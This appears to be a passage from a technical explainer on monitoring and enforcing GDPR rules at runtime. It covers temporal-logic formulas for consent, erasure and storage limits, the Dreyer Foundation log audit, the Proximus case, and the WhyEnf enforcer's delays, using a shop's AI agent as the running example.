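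Grosen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitorability. A rule is strongly monitorable if every finite trace can be continued to reach a final verdict, and weakly monitorable if at least one can. Suppose the shop writes a single rule, "no marketing email before the customer's first consent, and every access request eventually gets an answer". Until the customer consents, a marketing email would still produce the verdict "violated". After the first consent, only the duty to answer access requests remains, and because it has no deadline, the monitor can never reach a verdict. The combined rule is therefore weakly but not strongly monitorable.

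It is therefore usually better to monitor the parts of a rule separately, although this can delay a verdict. Amjad and colleagues give the example of the rule "a is true at some point, or a is false at some point", which is satisfied before anything has happened, although each half alone is undecided. Conflicting duties can have the same effect. Suppose one rule requires a shop to erase data within 30 days of a request, another requires it to keep invoices for ten years, and a customer asks it to erase last week's invoice. Separate monitors both return "undecided", because the shop can still comply with either rule on its own. A monitor for both rules together returns "violated" at once, because no continuation satisfies both. That verdict would probably reveal a missing exception in the translation rather than misconduct by the shop.

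*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) shows that monitors can still partially check non-monitorable rules. Even without a verdict, a list of open requests would be useful to the shop's staff.

### Rules that compare runs

So far each rule has been a set of traces, and a system satisfies the rule if every one of its traces is in the set. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this a trace property. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, each containing all the traces of an acceptable system. If T is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P and a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H.

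You can recognise a hyperproperty by finding runs that are each acceptable alone but not together. Suppose a shop's rule is that customers whose cases differ only in their address get the same decision. Two customers return the same shoes after ten days, and the agent refunds the one in Lyon but refuses the one in Naples. The Naples run doesn't break the rule on its own, because a shop that refused both customers would have complied.

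A small change in wording can turn a trace property into a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider compare two promises about a computer service's response time. "The mean response time in each execution is less than one second" is a trace property, but "The mean response time over all executions is less than one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow execution is acceptable if enough others are fast.

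Joining the records helps with some of these rules. If the shop writes all its refund decisions into one long trace, a check with memory can find the customers in Lyon and Naples. Pinisetty and colleagues do the same for data minimisation, treating repeated executions of a program as a single trace. But a joined record contains only the runs that happened, so a check can prove a violation by finding two unequal decisions, but it can't prove that the agent would treat the next pair alike, however many equal decisions it finds.

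For some rules, the definition of a violation depends on these missing runs. Noninterference, a confidentiality rule that Clarkson and Schneider formalise, requires that deleting the commands of users with high clearance would change nothing that users with low clearance see. A similar rule in the shop would be that one customer's private data must not affect what another customer is told. Checking it means comparing the real run with one in which the private data were absent. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a large class of rules that require a matching run to exist, observation alone can never show either that the rule holds or that it is broken.

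### Detecting a violation and preventing it

A monitor that can detect a violation can't always prevent it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a monitor can guarantee if it can only halt the program it watches, as many firewalls and operating-system controls do. Such a monitor sees only one run, so it can't precisely enforce a rule that compares runs. It also can't see future actions, and the program might stop at any moment, so it must reject any beginning that would be unlawful if the run ended there, even if a later action would put it right. And it must reject every unlawful run after finitely many steps. These conditions limit the monitor to enforcing safety properties.

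Within that limit, a monitor can enforce many rules with little memory. One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the program if the program tries to send a message in the second state.

Monitors still can't enforce some safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish between actions that a monitor can stop and actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare a policy that forbids logins for three time units after a failed attempt with one that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. Both are safety properties. A monitor can enforce the first by blocking logins, even though it can't prevent the failed attempt. It can't enforce the second, because a clock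 tick causes the violation and the monitor can't stop the clock. For the same reason, halting the shop's agent on day 30 would not help a customer who is waiting for access to their data.

Ligatti and colleagues study monitors with more powers. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, a suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all of these. They judge a monitor by its *soundness*, which means that everything it outputs obeys the rule, and its *transparency*, which means that it doesn't change the meaning of runs that were already lawful.

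The extra powers sometimes make no difference. Ligatti and colleagues prove that every kind of monitor enforces only safety properties if it must let each action of a lawful run through before it considers the next, and if the program might do anything in any order. When a run begins unlawfully but later actions could cure it, the monitor has to alter the beginning in case the program stops there. But that alteration interferes with the lawful run that might have followed. An AI agent comes close to meeting both conditions, since it typically waits for one tool's result before choosing its next step and can call its tools in almost any order.

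The extra powers do help when some changes are harmless. Ligatti and colleagues use the example of a San Francisco cable car, where passengers may show their ticket before or after boarding. If a passenger tries to board without having shown one, a monitor that can only halt the run must either risk letting someone ride without ever showing a ticket or risk stopping someone who would have shown one later. A monitor that can insert actions can have the passenger show the ticket to the driver at once, and showing it again later does no harm. Similarly, if the shop's agent is about to collect data and the trace contains no privacy notice, a monitor could send the notice first.

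### An enforcer must never manufacture consent

An enforcer can satisfy the formula "every use of the data follows a consent" by preventing any use without consent. But if it can also add any event to the log, it could instead record the customer's consent just before each marketing email, even if the customer never gave it.

Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, point out that letting the enforcer cause consent itself would defeat the principle of free consent. Their remedy is to state, for each event, whether the enforcer may cause it, suppress it or only observe it. For the consent rule, the enforcer may suppress a use of data but may only observe consent and withdrawal. The restriction on withdrawals is just as important, because otherwise the enforcer could keep the emails going by discarding the customer's message. For erasure, the enforcer may cause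 a deletion but may only observe the request. The formula doesn't contain these limits, so somebody has to specify them separately.

A rule is *enforceable* if a program with the stated powers can guarantee that the system follows it. Some rules are enforceable without being monitorable. An enforcer that can delete data can guarantee "the shop eventually erases data after a request" by deleting the data as soon as the request arrives, although no monitor could ever declare that rule violated. The rule doesn't meet the stricter standard that Hublet and colleagues call transparent enforceability, which requires the enforcer to act only when the system would otherwise break the rule. That moment never comes unless the rule sets a time limit, in which case some enforcers act just before the deadline.

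No algorithm can decide enforceability for every formula in first-order logic. The available tools accept only formulas of certain forms, so a rejection doesn't prove that a rule is unenforceable.

### Stricter substitutes

If enforcing a rule exactly is impossible or takes a lot of resources, the shop can enforce a simpler rule that guarantees it. Let ψ be the set of traces that the simpler rule allows. Then ψ is a *stricter substitute* for φ if every trace in ψ is also in φ. The shop loses the lawful runs that are in φ but not in ψ. Schneider notes the extreme case of a substitute that allows no runs at all, which guarantees every such rule but is useless.

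The earlier proof implies that the least strict memoryless substitute for the consent rule is a ban on all marketing email, because an email with no opt-in before it is unlawful. If 4,000 of the shop's 10,000 customers have opted in, the ban blocks 4,000 lawful emails in every mailing. A check with memory would block none of them, and it needs to store only one yes-or-no value for each customer. To replace the rule against using a chat for both training and research with a memoryless one, the shop can ban either use and keep the other.

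Substitutes can also replace rules that no monitor can check. Anyone who answers within 30 days also meets a duty to answer eventually, but the 30-day rule forbids later answers that the original duty allows. For rules about information leaking between users, Schneider observes that monitors described as preventing leaks enforce a stronger rule. The shop could do something similar by telling its refund tool only whether the purchase was made in the last 30 days, not the date. A person would then have to handle any refund that depended on the exact date.

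A simple rule isn't always stricter than the law it replaces. A shop might use "Delete customer data after 90 days" as a substitute for the GDPR's limit on storage. If the shop no longer needs the data after ten days, the rule allows 80 days of unlawful storage. The rule also forbids lawful storage if the shop needs the data for a six-month guarantee. To call the rule a stricter substitute, the shop would have to show that its customers' data are always still necessary on day 90.

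Blocking lawful actions can also break a different law. A filter that stops every message containing a full order history would reduce the risk of disclosing data to the wrong person, but it would also stop the shop's answers to access requests, which must contain that history. So the shop needs to test a substitute rule against its legal duties to act, as well as against the ban that the rule replaces.

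For rules that compare runs, removing some of a system's possible behaviour can even cause a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it follows the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If somebody restricts the system to outputting the secret bit, every output it produces was possible before, but each one now reveals the secret.

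### Six GDPR clauses

The table applies the four questions to one formal version of each clause and also lists the power a program would need to prevent violations. The erasure rule has no time limit here because Article 17 itself contains no number. With a 30-day limit, the answers for erasure would match those for access.

| Clause, as a rule for the shop | Needs memory? | Does every violation show in a finite beginning? | Can a final verdict always still be reached? | Compares runs? | What prevention requires |
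|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b): every tool call serves a declared purpose | No | Yes | Yes | No | Blocking the call |
| Articles 6(1)(a) and 7(3): no marketing email without current consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocking the email |
| Article 13(1): a privacy notice no later than the moment of collection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocking the collection or sending the notice |
| Article 15(1): access within 30 days of a request | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Granting access without waiting for the agent |
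| Article 17(1): erasure at some point after a valid request | Yes | No | No | No | Erasing the data without waiting for the agent |
| Article 5(1)(c): no more detail than the refund decision needs | Yes, across runs | Not in one run | Not from one run | Yes | A stricter substitute, such as a yes-or-no field instead of a date |

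## Rules that depend on what happened before

Under the GDPR, a use of customer data that was lawful on Monday can be unlawful on Tuesday if the customer has since withdrawn consent, restricted the use of a record or had it erased. A monitor can't detect these changes from the use alone, but it can check each use as it happens if it stores a few facts about each customer.

### Consent and withdrawal over six events

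The formula that Arfelt and colleagues wrote for Article 6(1) accepts any earlier consent or any earlier claim of another legal ground, so a consent from 2019 would justify a use today even if the person withdrew it in 2020. Their formula for Article 7(3) takes withdrawal into account:

```
use(data, item, d) IMPLIES
    (ONCE legal_grounds(d, data))
    OR (NOT revoke(d, data) SINCE consent(d, data))
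```

Here `data` is a class of data, such as email addresses, `item` is one record and `d` is the person. Each use now needs either a claim of another legal ground or a consent that the person has not since withdrawn. Any use that breaks the Article 6(1) formula also breaks the Article 7(3) formula, so the shop can run only the second.

Suppose the shop sends marketing email to a customer called Ana, whose address is in row 12 of its database. The monitor keeps a list of consents in force and a list of legal grounds the shop has claimed.

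| Event | Consents in force afterwards | Grounds claimed so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday: `consent(Ana, email)` | Ana, email | None | Nothing to check |
| 2. Tuesday: `use(email, row 12, Ana)`, a marketing email | Ana, email | None | Passes |
| 3. Wednesday: `revoke(Ana, email)` | None | None | Nothing to check |
| 4. Thursday: `use(email, row 12, Ana)`, a marketing email | None | None | Violation |
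| 5. Friday: `legal_grounds(Ana, email)`, because Ana places an order | None | Ana, email | Nothing to check |
| 6. Saturday: `use(email, row 12, Ana)`, a marketing email | None | Ana, email | Passes |

The monitor handles the first five events correctly without looking back at the log. It then passes Saturday's email, although Ana withdrew her consent on Wednesday and hasn't opted in again. The formula causes this error. On Friday the shop gained a legal ground for using Ana's address to handle her order, but neither `legal_grounds` nor `use` records a purpose, so under the formula that ground also covers marketing, and it never expires.

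Other formulas include the purpose but leave out something else. Hublet and colleagues give this example:

```
uses(app, data, user, purpose) IMPLIES ONCE consent(user, app, purpose)
```

Kahani and colleagues also match consent to purpose in C-Trace. As written, neither formula lets a withdrawal cancel an earlier consent. A version for the shop would need both features, plus an event for the end of a legal ground:

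```
use(data, item, d, purpose) IMPLIES
    (NOT revoke(d, data, purpose) SINCE consent(d, data, purpose))
    OR (NOT grounds_end(d, data, purpose) SINCE legal_grounds(d, data, purpose))
```

Under this rule Saturday's email is a violation, because Friday's ground covers sales and not marketing.

The result also depends on how the log groups events. SINCE checks for withdrawals only at points after the consent. If the log records a whole day's events at a single point, a customer who opts in at nine and withdraws at five will still count as consenting the next morning.

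### How far a withdrawal reaches

The Article 7(3) formula blocks every use after a withdrawal, including uses of data that the shop collected while it had consent. Robol, Breaux and colleagues call this retroactive withdrawal in *Consent verification monitoring* (2022). Under non-retroactive withdrawal, the shop can't use data it collects after the withdrawal, but it may keep using data it already has. Their framework supports both kinds, and they write that the GDPR permits the non-retroactive kind. A monitor for non-retroactive withdrawal also has to record when the shop collected each item and whether consent was in force at the time.

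Non-retroactive withdrawal of consent, if it means that data collected before the withdrawal can still be processed, is hard to reconcile with the GDPR. Article 7(3) protects only processing that took place before the withdrawal, and Article 17(1)(b) requires the controller to erase the data if it has no other legal ground for processing it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this situation in *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022), where a subscriber had asked the Belgian company Proximus to leave his contact details out of its telephone directories. The court treated his request as a withdrawal of consent. It held that he could then demand erasure, and it treated continued publication without another legal ground as unlawful. Proximus already had his details when he withdrew consent, so the case supports the stricter reading, and the shop's monitor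 should block later uses of old data too.

### Restriction, objection and erasure

Article 18 lets people restrict the use of their data in some situations, for example while the controller checks whether disputed data are accurate. MonPoly doesn't accept every form of formula, so Arfelt and colleagues write this rule as a description of the violation:

```
use(data, item, d) AND (NOT repeal(data, item, d) SINCE restrict(data, item, d))
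```

The formula is true when the shop uses a record that the customer has restricted and not yet released. It is stricter than Article 18(2), which still allows some uses, such as those for legal claims. `repeal` means that the customer lifts the restriction, but a restriction on disputed data can also end when the controller finishes checking the data.

Article 21(1) gives people a right to object to processing that rests on a public task or legitimate interests. The formula is:

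```
use(data, item, d) IMPLIES (NOT object(d, data) SINCE legal_grounds(d, data))
```

Read literally, this rule is too broad. It requires a `legal_grounds` event before every use, so it would flag a marketing email to a customer who had properly opted in. It should apply only to uses that rest on one of the article's two grounds, but `use` doesn't record which ground the shop relies on.

For erased data, the formula forbids any use after deletion:

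```
use(data, item, d) IMPLIES NOT ONCE delete(data, item, d)
```

No later event can make the item usable again, so it matters what `item` refers to. Arfelt and colleagues allow it to be either a database row or the data itself, such as a phone number. If `item` is a row number, a customer who returns and gives the same phone number gets a new row, which the shop may use. The shop could never use that phone number again if the number itself were the identifier, and the monitor would have to keep the number the shop was supposed to erase.

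### Keeping a summary instead of the log

*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) describes an online monitor that keeps a table for each temporal operator and updates it at each point in the trace. This avoids rereading the whole log at every event, which would take longer as the log grew.

For consent, let Cᵢ be the set of pairs of person and data class for which someone consents at point i, and let Rᵢ be the set of pairs for which someone withdraws. The set of consents in force, Sᵢ, starts empty and changes like this:

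Sᵢ = Cᵢ ∪ (Sᵢ₋₁ \ Rᵢ)

A consent is in force at point i if the person gives it then, or if it was in force just before and the person doesn't withdraw it. Checking the table therefore always gives the same result as rereading the log, and the monitor can discard each event after updating the table. For ONCE, the monitor only adds entries.

For rules with time limits, the monitor must also store the age of each entry. If the shop decides that consent lapses after two years, the monitor adds the elapsed time to each entry's age at every update and drops entries older than two years.

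Basin and colleagues prove that the data such a monitor stores are at most polynomial in the number of distinct values that have appeared in the log, however long the monitor has been running. The result holds for formulas whose tables are all finite, provided that only a fixed number of points can share a timestamp. A million emails to the same 10,000 customers add nothing to the shop's list of consents. New customers lengthen that list, and the list of erased records can only grow.

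Some formulas would need an infinite table. Suppose the shop wants to find surveys sent to customers who had no open complaint at some moment in the previous 30 days. A list of everyone without an open complaint would have to include every possible customer number. Basin and colleagues avoid this by rewriting such formulas so that the table contains only people to whom the shop sends a survey within the time limit.

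### When a summary is not enough

Sometimes the monitor can't determine what to store because the meaning of an earlier event depends on a later one. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) reports this problem in parts of two US laws, HIPAA on health information and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) on financial information.

Under one version of a GLBA rule, a bank may disclose a customer's non-public information to an unaffiliated company only if it has notified the customer of the disclosure or does so within 30 days. Suppose the bank sends a notice in March and discloses data in June. Whether the March notice counts depends on which company receives the data and what kind of data it is. Once the company and the data are known, a program can check whether the notice covers them. But in March the program can't list every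 company and kind of data the notice might cover, because that list could be infinite.

Chowdhury and colleagues built a monitor, précis, that summarises what it can and searches the log for the rest. It works in four steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, précis examines each condition about the past. It checks whether everything needed to evaluate the condition is available when the earlier event happens, or whether some of it comes only from a later event. It marks the condition as summarisable only if nothing has to come from later.
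2. As each new event arrives, précis updates the tables for the summarisable conditions.
3. When it has to decide whether an event complies, it looks up those conditions in the tables and searches the stored log for the others.
4. If the rule also allows a later action to satisfy it, such as a notice within 30 days, précis waits until the time is up before it decides.

If every condition about the past is summarisable, the monitor can discard old log entries. Otherwise, it has to keep all entries of the kinds mentioned in the conditions that are not summarisable.

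Chowdhury and colleagues compared précis with a version that searched the log for everything. They used randomly generated traces and selected clauses from each law.

| Law | Past conditions that précis could summarise | Speed-up with the log in memory | Speed-up with the log on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 7 of 8 | 2.5 to 6.5 times | 3.5 to 10 times |
| GLBA | 4 of 9 | 1.25 to 1.5 times | About the same as in memory |

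The gain was small for GLBA because précis still had to search the log for more than half of the conditions. The summaries also took a lot of memory. With no time limit on the past, memory use grew in proportion to the length of the trace, reaching as much as 2.2 gigabytes for 13,000 events, or about 170 kilobytes per event. At that rate, a million events would need about 170 gigabytes. Chowdhury and colleagues consider the memory use they measured reasonable and suggest compression.

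The counts in the table don't measure the two laws as a whole, because Chowdhury and colleagues deliberately chose policies with some summarisable conditions and because the way they wrote each formula affected the result. Their HIPAA formula for patient authorisations checks whether the patient sent the hospital a message in the past, then checks, at the time of disclosure, whether that message is a valid authorisation. The monitor can therefore store a list of messages and leave the second check until later. The GLBA formula for notices puts the test inside the condition about the past, which prevents this. If a notice's coverage depends only on its content, the bank could move the test out of that condition and store a list of the messages it has sent to each customer, though it would still have to keep the messages themselves.

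The shop's consent rule avoids the problem because the opt-in form specifies the purpose and the class of data. A free-text consent such as "you can write to me about things like this" would reintroduce the problem, since nobody could list in advance what it covers.

### An audit of 587 grant applications

Arfelt and colleagues tried their formulas on a real log from the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants to support the legal and architectural professions. A caseworker screens each application, two to four reviewers assess it, and the board decides. Successful applicants then receive payments until the grant period ends. The log covers December 2013 to June 2015 and contains 12,151 events from 587 applications.

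The log was about grants, so it had no entries such as "consent" or "use of personal data". Arfelt and colleagues first had to work out what each kind of entry meant under the GDPR.

| Log entry | GDPR action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Application received | Consent to use of the application | Applicants had to tick a consent box to submit the form |
| Review, and various other steps | Use of the application | Reviewers read the whole application |
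| Approve | Legal ground for using the account number | The foundation now needs to pay the applicant |
| Payout | Use of the account number | The payment goes to that account |
| Retract application | Request for deletion | The foundation has no further purpose for the data |
| Notify (rejected) | Deletion of the application | The foundation deletes rejected applications |
| Complete | Deletion of the application and account number | No purpose for keeping them remains |
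| Round ends | None | This step uses no personal data |

Each application had exactly one applicant, so the application number could also identify the applicant. A small program translated the log, and MonPoly checked it almost instantly.

The foundation handled application 63 lawfully. It received the application on 8 January 2014, which counts as consent, and reviewers read it in March. The approval on 16 April gave the foundation a ground for using the account number, and it made the first payout on 26 June. On 3 May 2015 the foundation marked the application as complete, which counts as deletion.

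MonPoly found 17 violations in the whole log: eight of the requirement that processing be lawful under Article 6(1), eight of the duty to delete under Article 17(1), and one of the ban on using deleted data.

| Violations | What happened | When the same kind of event is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | An applicant's account number entered the system before approval | After approval |
| 1 | The foundation paid out a grant with no recorded approval | After approval |
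| 8 | Applicants retracted their applications, and no deletion followed | When deletion follows within 30 days |
| 1 | The foundation recorded a final payment after marking the application as complete | Before completion |

No memoryless check could have found any of these violations without also flagging lawful applications. A check that flagged every use of an account number would catch the payment without approval, but it would also flag the payouts for application 63. The eight cases of missing deletion contain no wrongful event to flag, because the applicant did nothing wrong by retracting and the violation is the absence of a deletion. To detect it, a monitor must store the request and track when the 30 days end. For the other nine cases, it only needs to record whether an approval or a deletion has taken place.

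The log ends almost three years before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, so the foundation had no duty to comply with it at the time. The audit therefore shows that the method works on real records, not that the foundation broke this law.

Arfelt and colleagues say that, by the letter of the GDPR, none of the 17 violations was a false alarm. That claim depends on how they read the log. Seven of the violations rest on their view that the foundation had no legal ground to ask for an account number before approval. A lawyer might answer that Article 6(1)(b) allows processing necessary for steps a person requests before a contract, and that this could include collecting bank details. The payment logged without an approval could have been approved without anyone recording it.

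Arfelt and colleagues also interpret deletion in the foundation's favor. They count "Complete" as deletion because the foundation no longer had a reason to keep the data, but the entry doesn't show that anyone deleted them. If the foundation kept every completed application, the audit would miss as few or as many possible violations as there were applications that reached that stage, which could be very few or hundreds. In that case, the late payment record would be late paperwork and not a use of deleted data. The eight retracted applications are the strongest finding, which Arfelt and colleagues attribute to the lack of any process for deleting such data.

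### When the relevant past is in another system

The events in the Dreyer audit were all in one log, but those in the Proximus case were spread across several companies. On 13 January 2019, a subscriber asked Proximus to leave him out of its directories, and Proximus changed his status in its system. On 31 January, his telephone operator, Telenet, sent Proximus a routine update that didn't mark his new details as confidential. Proximus's software automatically processed the update and put him back in the directories. He discovered this in August and complained, and the Belgian data protection authority fined Proximus €20,000.

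Proximus had received the withdrawal, but its system relied on a status field that the next update could overwrite. A monitor running the Article 7(3) formula on the sequence of events would have flagged the new publication if it counted only the subscriber's own agreement as consent. If it had treated every entry not marked confidential as new consent, it would have allowed the publication. A monitor at Telenet would have had no record of a withdrawal.

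The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/21* (2022), explains that when a person withdraws consent, a company in Proximus's position must inform both the operator that supplied the data and the directories to which it has passed the data. Where several controllers rely on the same consent, the person needs to tell only one of them. So a controller's own log may not record the withdrawal that makes its next use of the data unlawful.

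The same thing can happen inside the shop. Ana might unsubscribe through a link in an email on Wednesday and chat with the agent on Thursday. If the monitor starts each chat with an empty memory, the consent rule blocks every marketing email, including lawful ones, because the chat contains no opt-in. The rules on restricted and erased data instead let everything through, because the chat contains no restriction or deletion. If the monitor loads an old list of opt-ins without the latest withdrawals, the consent rule lets unlawful emails through.

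The monitor therefore has to start with the shop's current records for that customer and receive changes from other channels during the chat. In a design by Robol and colleagues, a single consent service logs every grant and withdrawal, which keeps the monitor's memory up to date. Some services must request permission before they read personal data, so the monitor can refuse. Trusted services read the database directly, and the monitor checks their access log afterwards, when it can only report a violation.

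Robol and colleagues also recommend that organisations tag data with the time of collection and the purposes to which the person consented. A memoryless check could read these tags, but if the person withdraws consent, the tags become outdated on every copy of the data, including copies at other companies, and somebody has to update them all.

Records from other systems can also arrive late or out of order. Suppose a partner company sends the shop a file on Friday that contains Ana's opt-in from Monday. If the monitor orders records by arrival time, that opt-in comes after her withdrawal on Wednesday and appears to renew her consent. The shop has to place each consent and withdrawal in the trace at the time Ana made it.

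## Duties to act, with and without deadlines

A monitor placed between the shop's agent and its tools can block a marketing email sent without consent, because sending the email is the violation. If the shop fails to erase a customer's data, however, the monitor has no action to block. The log contains the customer's request followed by whatever else the shop did that month, and every entry may be lawful. The eight retracted grant applications in the Dreyer log followed the same pattern.

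In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues call a rule a provision if compliance depends only on past and present behaviour, and an obligation if it depends on future behaviour. A program can enforce a provision by reacting to what the system is about to do, but to enforce an obligation it may have to act while the system is doing nothing.

### Erasure within 30 days

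The erasure rule by Arfelt and colleagues has the same form as their access rule:

```
deletion_request(data, item, d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d] delete(data, item, d)
```

Suppose the log counts time in whole days and Ana asks the shop on day 0 to erase her phone number. The monitor adds the number's record and the date to a list of open requests. If the shop deletes the record on day 12, the monitor removes the entry. If the shop does nothing, the verdict stays undecided through day 30, because the shop could still delete the record before that day ends. On day 31 the shop can no longer delete the record within the time limit, so the verdict becomes violated. The shop should still delete the record, but doing so on day 32 won't change the verdict.

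If Ana asks again on day 20, the new request has its own deadline on day 50 and doesn't extend the old one. A single deletion by day 30 satisfies both, so the monitor only has to store the oldest open request for each record.

The monitor also has to detect that day 31 has arrived. A program that reads only the shop's events gets the time from the next timestamp. If nothing enters the log between day 25 and day 60, the program doesn't report the violation until day 60. A regular clock signal prevents this delay. Checking a ban doesn't require one, because the forbidden action is itself an event with a timestamp.

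Arfelt and colleagues take the 30-day limit from Recital 59 of the GDPR, which gives controllers at most a month to respond to requests. But Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", so the month is an outer limit. If the shop can erase a record in five minutes but routinely waits four weeks, the monitor will pass every case, although a regulator might well consider the delay undue.

### Storage limitation needs a number

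For storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e), Arfelt and colleagues write a formula with no time limit:

```
collect(data, item, d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY delete(data, item, d)
```

Suppose the shop collected a customer's address in 2018, the customer never came back, and the shop still has the address in December 2026. The monitor's verdict is undecided and would still be undecided in 2046, because the shop could always delete the address the next day. Only an infinite trace without a deletion violates this formula, which makes it a liveness property.

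The article itself is much less patient. The shop breaks it as soon as it keeps identifiable data for longer than its purposes require. The formula has lost the word "necessary", and with it the point at which storage becomes unlawful. A retention period puts such a point back:

```
collect(data, item, d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,730d] delete(data, item, d)
```

A monitor can check this in the same way as the erasure rule, and reports a violation on day 731. The shop has to choose the 730-day period itself and be able to defend it, because the GDPR doesn't set the number. Recital 39 says the controller should set time limits for erasure or for a periodic review, and Article 13(2)(a) requires the controller to tell people the storage period or, if that isn't possible, the criteria used to determine it. A programmer who fills in the number while writing the formula is therefore making a legal decision.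 One number for the whole database is unlikely to be enough, since the right period may differ between delivery addresses and chat transcripts, for example.

Counting from the day of collection doesn't suit regular customers. Under the formula above, the shop would have to delete a customer's address after two years even with a parcel on its way. A period of two years after the last order is more sensible:

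```
order(d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[1s,730d] (order(d) OR delete_record(d))
```

Each order must now be followed within 730 days by another order or by the deletion of the customer's record. The interval starts at one second because otherwise every order would satisfy the formula by itself. Nobody has to know at the time that an order is the last one. The formula doesn't cover people who register and never order anything, so the shop needs a second rule that counts from registration.

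Periodic reviews can have deadlines too. A monitor can check that somebody reviewed each record within the past year, but not whether the reviewer was right to keep it. Similarly, a monitor for the 730-day rule checks whether the shop keeps to the period it chose, not whether the shop still needs the data.

### Acting on the last day

A report on day 31 that Ana's data hasn't been deleted comes too late to prevent the violation. Hublet and colleagues built an enforcer, WhyEnf, that can prevent it by deleting the data.

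WhyEnf can intervene at three moments. Before the system performs an action that WhyEnf can block, such as using data, it requests instructions from WhyEnf. After an action that WhyEnf can only observe, such as a deletion request, WhyEnf can trigger another in response. Just before each tick of the clock, WhyEnf can trigger an action even if the system has reported nothing.

Hublet and colleagues trace a deletion request that arrives on day 10:

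| Moment | Days left to delete | What WhyEnf does |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10, when the request arrives | 30 | Records a duty to delete the item |
| End of day 10 | 30 | Nothing |
| End of day 11 | 29 | Nothing |
| End of day 39 | 1 | Nothing |
| End of day 40 | 0 | Orders the deletion and drops the duty |
| Day 50, when the system uses a different item | No open duty | Lets the use go ahead |

WhyEnf rewrites the duty each day between the request and the deadline, leaving one day less to fulfil it. `EVENTUALLY[0,30]` becomes `EVENTUALLY[0,29]`, and so on down to `EVENTUALLY[0,0]`. While time remains, WhyEnf can carry the duty over to the next day. When none remains, only an immediate deletion satisfies the rule. If the shop had deleted the item itself on day 25, the duty would have disappeared and WhyEnf would not have intervened.

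This works only because the rule has a deadline. Hublet and colleagues prove that if an enforcer can guarantee a rule without ever altering a lawful run, the rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows in some finite beginning of the run. The enforcer has to alter any unlawful run at some point, when it has seen only a finite beginning. It would make the same alteration to every run with that beginning, so none of those runs can be lawful.

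"Eventually delete" is not a safety property, so WhyEnf can enforce only a stricter version with a deadline, such as 730 days, that someone has to choose.

EnfGuard, a later tool from the same research group, also acts just before deadlines and accepts more kinds of formula, including ones with sums and counts. Basin and colleagues use it for a broader erasure rule, in which one request covers all of a person's data:

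```
deletion_request(d) IMPLIES
    EVENTUALLY[0,30d] FORALL item. (personal_data(item, d) IMPLIES delete(item))
```

This means Ana doesn't have to list her records, but it relies heavily on `personal_data`, the event that records which items are hers. Read literally, the formula is satisfied if, at any moment within the 30 days, the log contains no `personal_data` events about her, even if the shop has deleted nothing. The system therefore has to report all of her data whenever the enforcer checks the rule.

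An enforcer that always waits until day 30 satisfies the formula but may breach the duty to erase without undue delay. The shop should use it as a backstop for a faster procedure, or give it a much shorter deadline. Mistaken requests are also more dangerous with an enforcer than with a monitor. If the shop logs a deletion request for an invoice that tax law requires it to keep, a monitor raises a false alarm on day 31, whereas an enforcer destroys the invoice on day 30.

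### How much delay enforcement adds

Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on the Dreyer log with seven of Arfelt and colleagues' formulas. It could enforce six of them, counting storage limitation with a chosen bound. It could not enforce a data minimisation formula that requires the foundation to eventually use all the data it collects. To guarantee that, an enforcer would have to block all collection or make the foundation use the data, and WhyEnf could not trigger uses.

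Hublet and colleagues had no access to the foundation's live system, so they replayed the log, which after processing held 5,630 events over 515 days. They sped up the replay until WhyEnf could no longer respond within one simulated day. It still responded in time for all six rules at 400,000 times the original speed, when a day lasted about a fifth of a second. For each rule, the table gives the delays at the highest speed WhyEnf could sustain.

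| Rule | Events per second | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete collected data within a chosen period | 632 | 0.19 ms | 14 ms |
| Erase data within 30 days of a request | 632 | 0.19 ms | 19 ms |
| Notify processors within 30 days of a request | 202 | 4.6 ms | 26 ms |
| Inform people when collecting their data | 202 | 2.9 ms | 13 ms |
| Use data only with consent or another legal ground | 405 | 2.6 ms | 15 ms |
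| The same, taking withdrawal of consent into account | 51 | 20 ms | 96 ms |

The two pure duties to delete were the fastest to enforce, because WhyEnf can enforce them without keeping a history of events. The rule on withdrawn consent was the slowest. In separate tests on web applications, Basin and colleagues report that enforcing six GDPR requirements added at most 10 milliseconds.

These figures leave out the time the system needs to carry out an order. For enforcement to work in real time, Hublet and colleagues require that

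t > δ_S + 2δ_SE + δ_E

where t is the time between clock ticks, δ_S is the longest the system takes to report its actions and carry out the enforcer's orders, δ_SE is the longest a message takes between the two, and δ_E is the enforcer's longest delay. With a tick of one day, 19 milliseconds hardly matter. But if the shop needs two days to remove a record from all its backups, δ_S alone exceeds t. An order on day 30 would then produce a deletion on day 32. The shop would have to give the enforcer a deadline of 28 days or less, so that the deletion finishes in time.

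### Duties that nobody can meet

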